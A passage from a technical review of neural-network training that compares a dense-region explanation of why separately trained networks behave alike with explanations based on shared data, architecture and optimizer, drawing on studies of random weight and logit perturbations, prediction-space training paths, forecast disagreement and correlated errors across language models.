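In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), showed that RandOpt's gains don't depend on changing the weights. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a random number to the score of each word, keeping the same numbers for every question. They made 1,000 such variants, kept the best 50 and let them vote. The table compares this with RandOpt, which had 5,000 variants, and with a simple vote among 50 answers that the original model had sampled at random. All the results are for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

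| Task | Original model | Noise in the weights | Sampling and voting | Bias on word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| School mathematics | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

Voting works because right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, 50 votes will usually pick the right one. On weaker models, choosing the best variants before voting also matters, because too many of the unselected ones are wrong.

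Small changes to the weights seem to act much like changes to the word scores. Dufour and colleagues estimated how the noise shifted those scores, using only the slope of the scores with respect to the weights. At the noise level in their experiments, this estimate reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's choice of word. Many of the nearby "experts" may therefore be the same model with slightly different preferences among words. Gan and Isola found something similar on school mathematics, where 19.0 points of RandOpt's 86.7% accuracy came from questions the original model had answered correctly in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

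The reply removes RandOpt's accuracy as evidence for a dense region, but it doesn't show that no such region exists. Gan and Isola measured density with single models, without voting. Their measurements also cover models of up to 32 billion weights, while the language experiments by Dufour and colleagues stop at 7 billion. Dufour and colleagues also say that useful structure may exist around pretrained weights.

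### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

The region of weight space around a pretrained model also depends on the optimizer that produced the model. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each with several optimizers on mathematics, programming and following instructions. Across many step sizes, they compared the loss on the new task with the loss on the pretraining text. For the same amount learned, fine-tuning all the weights with the pretraining optimizer caused the least forgetting, whether that was AdamW or Muon. AdamW also caused the least forgetting in Llama-2-7B, a larger model pretrained with AdamW, but the researchers had no Muon-pretrained model of similar size to test the reverse.

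Liu and colleagues base their explanation on the curvature of the pretraining loss. At the end of pretraining the slope is close to zero, so changing the weights causes little forgetting along the flatter directions and much more along the sharply curved ones. They argue that each optimizer shapes the network's activations differently, and that further updates from the same optimizer then follow the flatter directions more closely. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but the two pretrained models did differ, with average stable ranks of 66 for AdamW and 115 for Muon.

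The best optimizer for fine-tuning depends on the one used for pretraining, which suggests that AdamW and Muon reach points with different local geometry. A low-loss path can still join models trained with the two optimizers, as it did for the language models trained from separate random starts. But the low-loss region around a point on that path can be wide along the directions AdamW moves the weights and narrow along the directions Muon moves them, so a single measure of flatness or local entropy can miss the difference that matters for further training.

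## Do the networks behave alike even when their weights differ?

Separately trained networks often make similar predictions even when their weights are far apart. The best evidence is a study of more than 2,000 image networks whose predictions followed much the same path during training, largely regardless of optimizer or starting weights. But equally accurate networks can disagree on individual examples, especially when data are scarce or the signal is weak. Shared training data and architecture explain much of the similarity, but not all of it, even without dense regions of weight space.

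### A space of predictions

Mao and colleagues placed networks of any architecture in one space of predictions by representing each network as the probabilities it assigns to every class on every example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this gives 500,000 numbers per network. The ten probabilities for an image must sum to 1, so only nine are free, and the space has 450,000 dimensions.

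They measured the difference between two networks $u$ and $v$ with the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$d_B(u,v)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that network $u$ gives to class $c$ on example $n$. Two networks with identical predictions are at distance 0. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the distance on that example is 0.11. If the two networks give 0.99 to opposite classes, it is 1.61.

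The space has two natural landmarks: "ignorance", which gives every class the same probability, and "truth", which gives the right class a probability of 1. With ten classes, they are $\tfrac12\ln10\approx1.15$ apart. Networks with ordinary random weights start near ignorance. A network's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss.

### One path for many networks

Mao and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, counting each set of starting weights separately. The configurations covered six architectures with 0.3 million to 44 million weights, three optimizers (SGD, SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam), several batch sizes, and training with and without weight decay and data augmentation. The researchers saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 points in the space of predictions.

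They then looked for a few coordinates that reproduce the distances between all pairs of points. Their method resembles principal component analysis and gives each coordinate an eigenvalue $\Lambda_k$, with the largest first. The first $d$ coordinates capture a share

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\Lambda_k^2}}$$

of what the researchers call the stress. Three coordinates captured 76% and fifty captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment on ImageNet gave 84% for three coordinates on training images.

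These percentages partly reflect the set-up, because every run starts near ignorance and heads towards truth, so much of the variation is in how far each network has got. Mao and colleagues reproduced most of the picture from only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of networks early and late in training. They suggest the path is shared because all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

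The weights showed no such pattern. Across runs of one configuration from different starting weights, the share of variation that a few coordinates captured fell in proportion to the number of runs, as one would expect if every run moved in its own direction. Differences in neuron order alone could produce this result, but it still shows that networks can follow a shared path in their predictions without sharing one in their weights.

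### What separates the paths

To remove differences in speed, Mao and colleagues matched networks that had made equal progress from ignorance to truth and averaged the distances between them. Among networks that reached zero training error, the runs grouped mainly by architecture. Convolutional networks followed one kind of path, and fully connected networks and vision transformers followed another. A large residual network took nearly the same path as a small one, but faster.

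Architecture made the most difference, followed by the optimizer and batch size. In convolutional networks, runs with the same optimizer tended to group together. Weight decay, data augmentation, learning rate and starting weights made little difference. A network was typically about 0.05 from the average of the networks that differed from it only in starting weights, while runs with different configurations were about 0.15 apart.

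All three optimizers follow the gradient, so the study doesn't test very different algorithms such as L-BFGS or evolution strategies. It does give one reason to expect that some algorithms would behave differently. Natural gradient descent, which measures each step by how much it changes the predictions, would take the shortest route from uninformed predictions to correct ones, and that route lay far from the paths of all the trained networks.

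The differences were larger on test images. Median test error ranged from 9.6% for the large residual network to 39.7% for the fully connected one. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes, but some fully connected networks and vision transformers with the same test error lay in very different parts of the space.

A bad start also had lasting effects when Mao and colleagues trained networks on random labels before the correct ones. On the training images, most of these networks came within 0.15 of the ordinary ones in about three epochs and then followed the same path. On test images, they left that path later in training and finished with higher error. Pittorino and colleagues used nearly the same method to produce their sharp solutions. Agreement on the training images is weak evidence that networks are alike, because any two that fit those images perfectly must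 give the same answers on them.

### Equal error, different forecasts

The choice of optimizer can matter a lot even when it makes no visible difference to the error, as in one study of financial data. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network to predict the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for stocks in the S&P 500 index. They used SGD, Adam and Muon, with 13 runs for each combination, and tested on 564,795 observations.

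The errors were nearly the same everywhere. Of the 66 comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference, and a simple linear model beat all the networks. The forecasts themselves differed more. The table gives the typical distance between the forecasts of two runs, measured as the root of the mean squared difference:

| Network | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | An Adam run and a Muon run |
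|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 |
| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 |

Changing the optimizer changed the forecasts more than repeating a run did, although for the transformer the difference was within the uncertainty. Cortesi and colleagues then gave the optimizers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs.

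The differences were still small, at 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error. Two forecasts with independent errors of equal size would differ by about 141% of that error. This baseline is easy to beat, because much of the error is market noise that no forecaster can predict, so all the networks share it.

Small differences between networks can still matter in practice. Cortesi and colleagues ranked stocks by predicted volatility and built portfolios from the rankings. Two fully connected networks gave portfolios with almost the same return for their risk, but one portfolio replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. This comparison included years that the networks had trained on.

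The researchers attribute the differences partly to step size. When they cut SGD's step size tenfold in a fully connected network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss continued to fall. The larger step size had limited the curvature and stalled SGD before it reached a minimum. This supports the view of Pascanu and colleagues that the optimizer affects which kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

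### How often accurate classifiers disagree

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured how often networks disagree on nine small chemistry datasets. They trained ten copies of a small network on each dataset, drawing a new random sample of the training data for every copy. Any two samples have about 40% of the training examples in common. Accuracy differed between copies by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the copies disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

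Seven of the datasets pose yes-or-no questions about drug-like molecules, and the table below shows four of them. If two networks are each wrong on a fraction $e$ of the molecules and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction $2e(1-e)$. The last column shows this figure for comparison:

| Property | Training molecules | Error rate | Disagreement | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
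| Liver injury | 304 | 27.6% | 16.8% | 40.0% |
| Blocks the BACE enzyme | 968 | 22.1% | 16.1% | 34.4% |
| Enters the brain | 1,300 | 13.3% | 8.0% | 23.1% |
| Causes mutations | 4,658 | 22.1% | 15.2% | 34.4% |

The networks disagree at most about half as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the BACE data, two networks are both wrong on about 14% of the molecules, compared with the 5% expected from independent errors, but they still give different predictions for one molecule in six.

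The training sample seems to cause more of this disagreement than the starting weights do. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample from different starting weights didn't consistently reduce it, but averaging five trained on different samples reduced it by 40% to 54%.

Networks can also disagree when they have the same training data and nearly the same starting weights. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image networks on five medical tasks. They trained 50 copies for each combination of task and architecture, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main comparison, only two copies were significantly worse than the best one. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged across tasks and architectures from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

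Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually stay close in weight space but can still behave differently. The measure is strict, though, because it counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 copies gives a different answer. If each copy independently gave an odd answer on an image 1% of the time, two copies would disagree only about 2% of the time, but at least one of the 50 would give an odd answer about 39% of the time. The copies were also only loosely "equally accurate". In one case accuracy varied by up to 16%, though there were too few test images to show that the difference was real.

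### When to expect disagreement

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 1% of examples can disagree on at most 2%, because they agree wherever both are right. At an error rate of 25%, they can disagree on up to half. Scarce data and weak signals both raise the error rate, so they allow more disagreement between networks.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite a more precise rule, that independently trained networks disagree about as often as they are wrong, provided their votes are well calibrated. Suppose 70% of networks call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, and 70% of images with that split really are cats. A network is wrong with probability $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, and two networks disagree with the same probability. The chemistry networks disagreed less often than they were wrong, so they made the same mistakes more often than the rule predicts.

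For squared error, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an exact identity. If $\bar f$ is the average of two predictors $f_1$ and $f_2$, the mean squared difference between them is

$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on new data. Placing two networks of $n$ units side by side and halving their outputs gives a network of $2n$ units that computes the average. The average therefore can't be better than the best network of that size. If $R_n$ is the lowest error that any network of $n$ units can reach, and both networks come within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

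$$D(f_1,f_2)\le4\,(R_n-R_{2n}+\varepsilon).$$

Two nearly optimal networks must therefore agree closely, however far apart their weights are, if doubling their size would barely reduce their error. But $\varepsilon$ measures error on new data, and it may still be large after training on a few hundred examples.

The bound also explains how forecasting networks can have equal errors and still make different forecasts. If each network's error is 1% above the best that a network twice its size could reach, $D$ can be as much as 4% of that error. The difference between forecasts is the square root of $D$, so it can be as much as 20% of the typical error. Excess errors of 0.7% or less would be enough to allow the 5% to 17% differences that Cortesi and colleagues measured.

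### Shared data and architecture

These results suggest an alternative to the dense-region explanation: networks may behave alike because they have similar architectures and are trained on the same data, whatever the geometry of weight space. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for linear models, whose training paths on CIFAR-10 are similar to those of deep networks.

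In real data, a few directions contain most of the variation. When gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains a linear model, its error along a direction of strength $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, just as in a quadratic valley. With a step size of 0.1, 100 steps leave 0.003% of the error along a direction of strength 1, 37% at strength 0.1 and 90% at strength 0.01. The data therefore determine the order of learning, and every run learns the strong directions first.

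The weights can stay far apart during training. Suppose the linear model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights in only 100 directions, and in the other 900 they keep their random starting values. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, two runs begin about 45 apart and are still about 42 apart when both fit the data perfectly. The Hessian of a linear model under squared error is the same everywhere, so all the solutions are equally flat, and flatness can't explain why these runs make similar predictions.

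Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when they have no weight space in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. A regression estimated that sharing an architecture adds 7.6 percentage points to this agreement and sharing a developer adds 6.6, so most of the agreement above chance remains for models that share neither.

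More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after correcting for accuracy, and suggests that changing the architecture, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to reverse it. Overlapping training text could explain the trend, but so could the test questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Where the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error.

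The two explanations make the same predictions in some cases and different ones in others:

| Observation | Dense regions | Shared data and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from different starting weights behave alike | Expected if they reach equivalent regions | Expected |
| Larger networks agree more | Expected, since dense regions grow | Expected |
| Each architecture has its own path | No prediction | Expected |
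| Linear and deep networks follow similar paths | No prediction | Expected |
| Starting from random labels gives worse test predictions | Expected if the start leads to a sharper region | Not expected |
| Optimizers give different forecasts from the same start | Expected if they reach different regions | Not expected |

The last two rows show that data and architecture are not enough by themselves. Randomly drawn solutions also show this, because they already include the architecture's simplicity bias but generalise worse than trained ones in most tests. Adding the training method and its usual start near ignorance to the rival explanation, as Mao and colleagues do, would account for these cases, but it would also make the algorithm part of the explanation.

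### Experiments that could separate them

One test would compare the predictions of trained networks and randomly drawn solutions example by example. If only data and architecture matter, a trained network should agree with a random solution as often as with another trained network. In the accuracies that Pakman and colleagues reported for 600 handwritten training digits, full-batch gradient descent and a typical random solution differ by 13.5 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 13.5% of new images. Deciding between the explanations also requires knowing how often two trained networks disagree.

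A second test would train flat and sharp networks on the same data, choose pairs with equal test accuracy, and count how often they disagree. If dense regions cause similar behaviour, two flat networks should agree more often than two sharp ones. The accuracies must be equal because more accurate networks agree more often anyway. The networks that Mao and colleagues started from random labels don't meet this condition, since they also had higher test error.

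The most informative test would be to train networks on inputs that vary equally in every direction, unlike real data. The theory of dense regions comes mainly from models with random inputs of this kind, so it doesn't depend on the uneven structure of real data. If that structure is what makes networks alike, different training methods should find less similar networks without it.

Mao and colleagues ran a small version of this test with artificial inputs and labels from a random teacher network. When all input directions were equally strong, the paths of different training configurations separated more clearly than with uneven inputs, which supports the rival explanation. But the paths still lay close to a low-dimensional surface, and ten coordinates captured 87% of the stress when the networks started near ignorance. Mao and colleagues didn't measure local entropy, so the experiment doesn't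 show whether the networks whose paths separated also ended in regions of different density.
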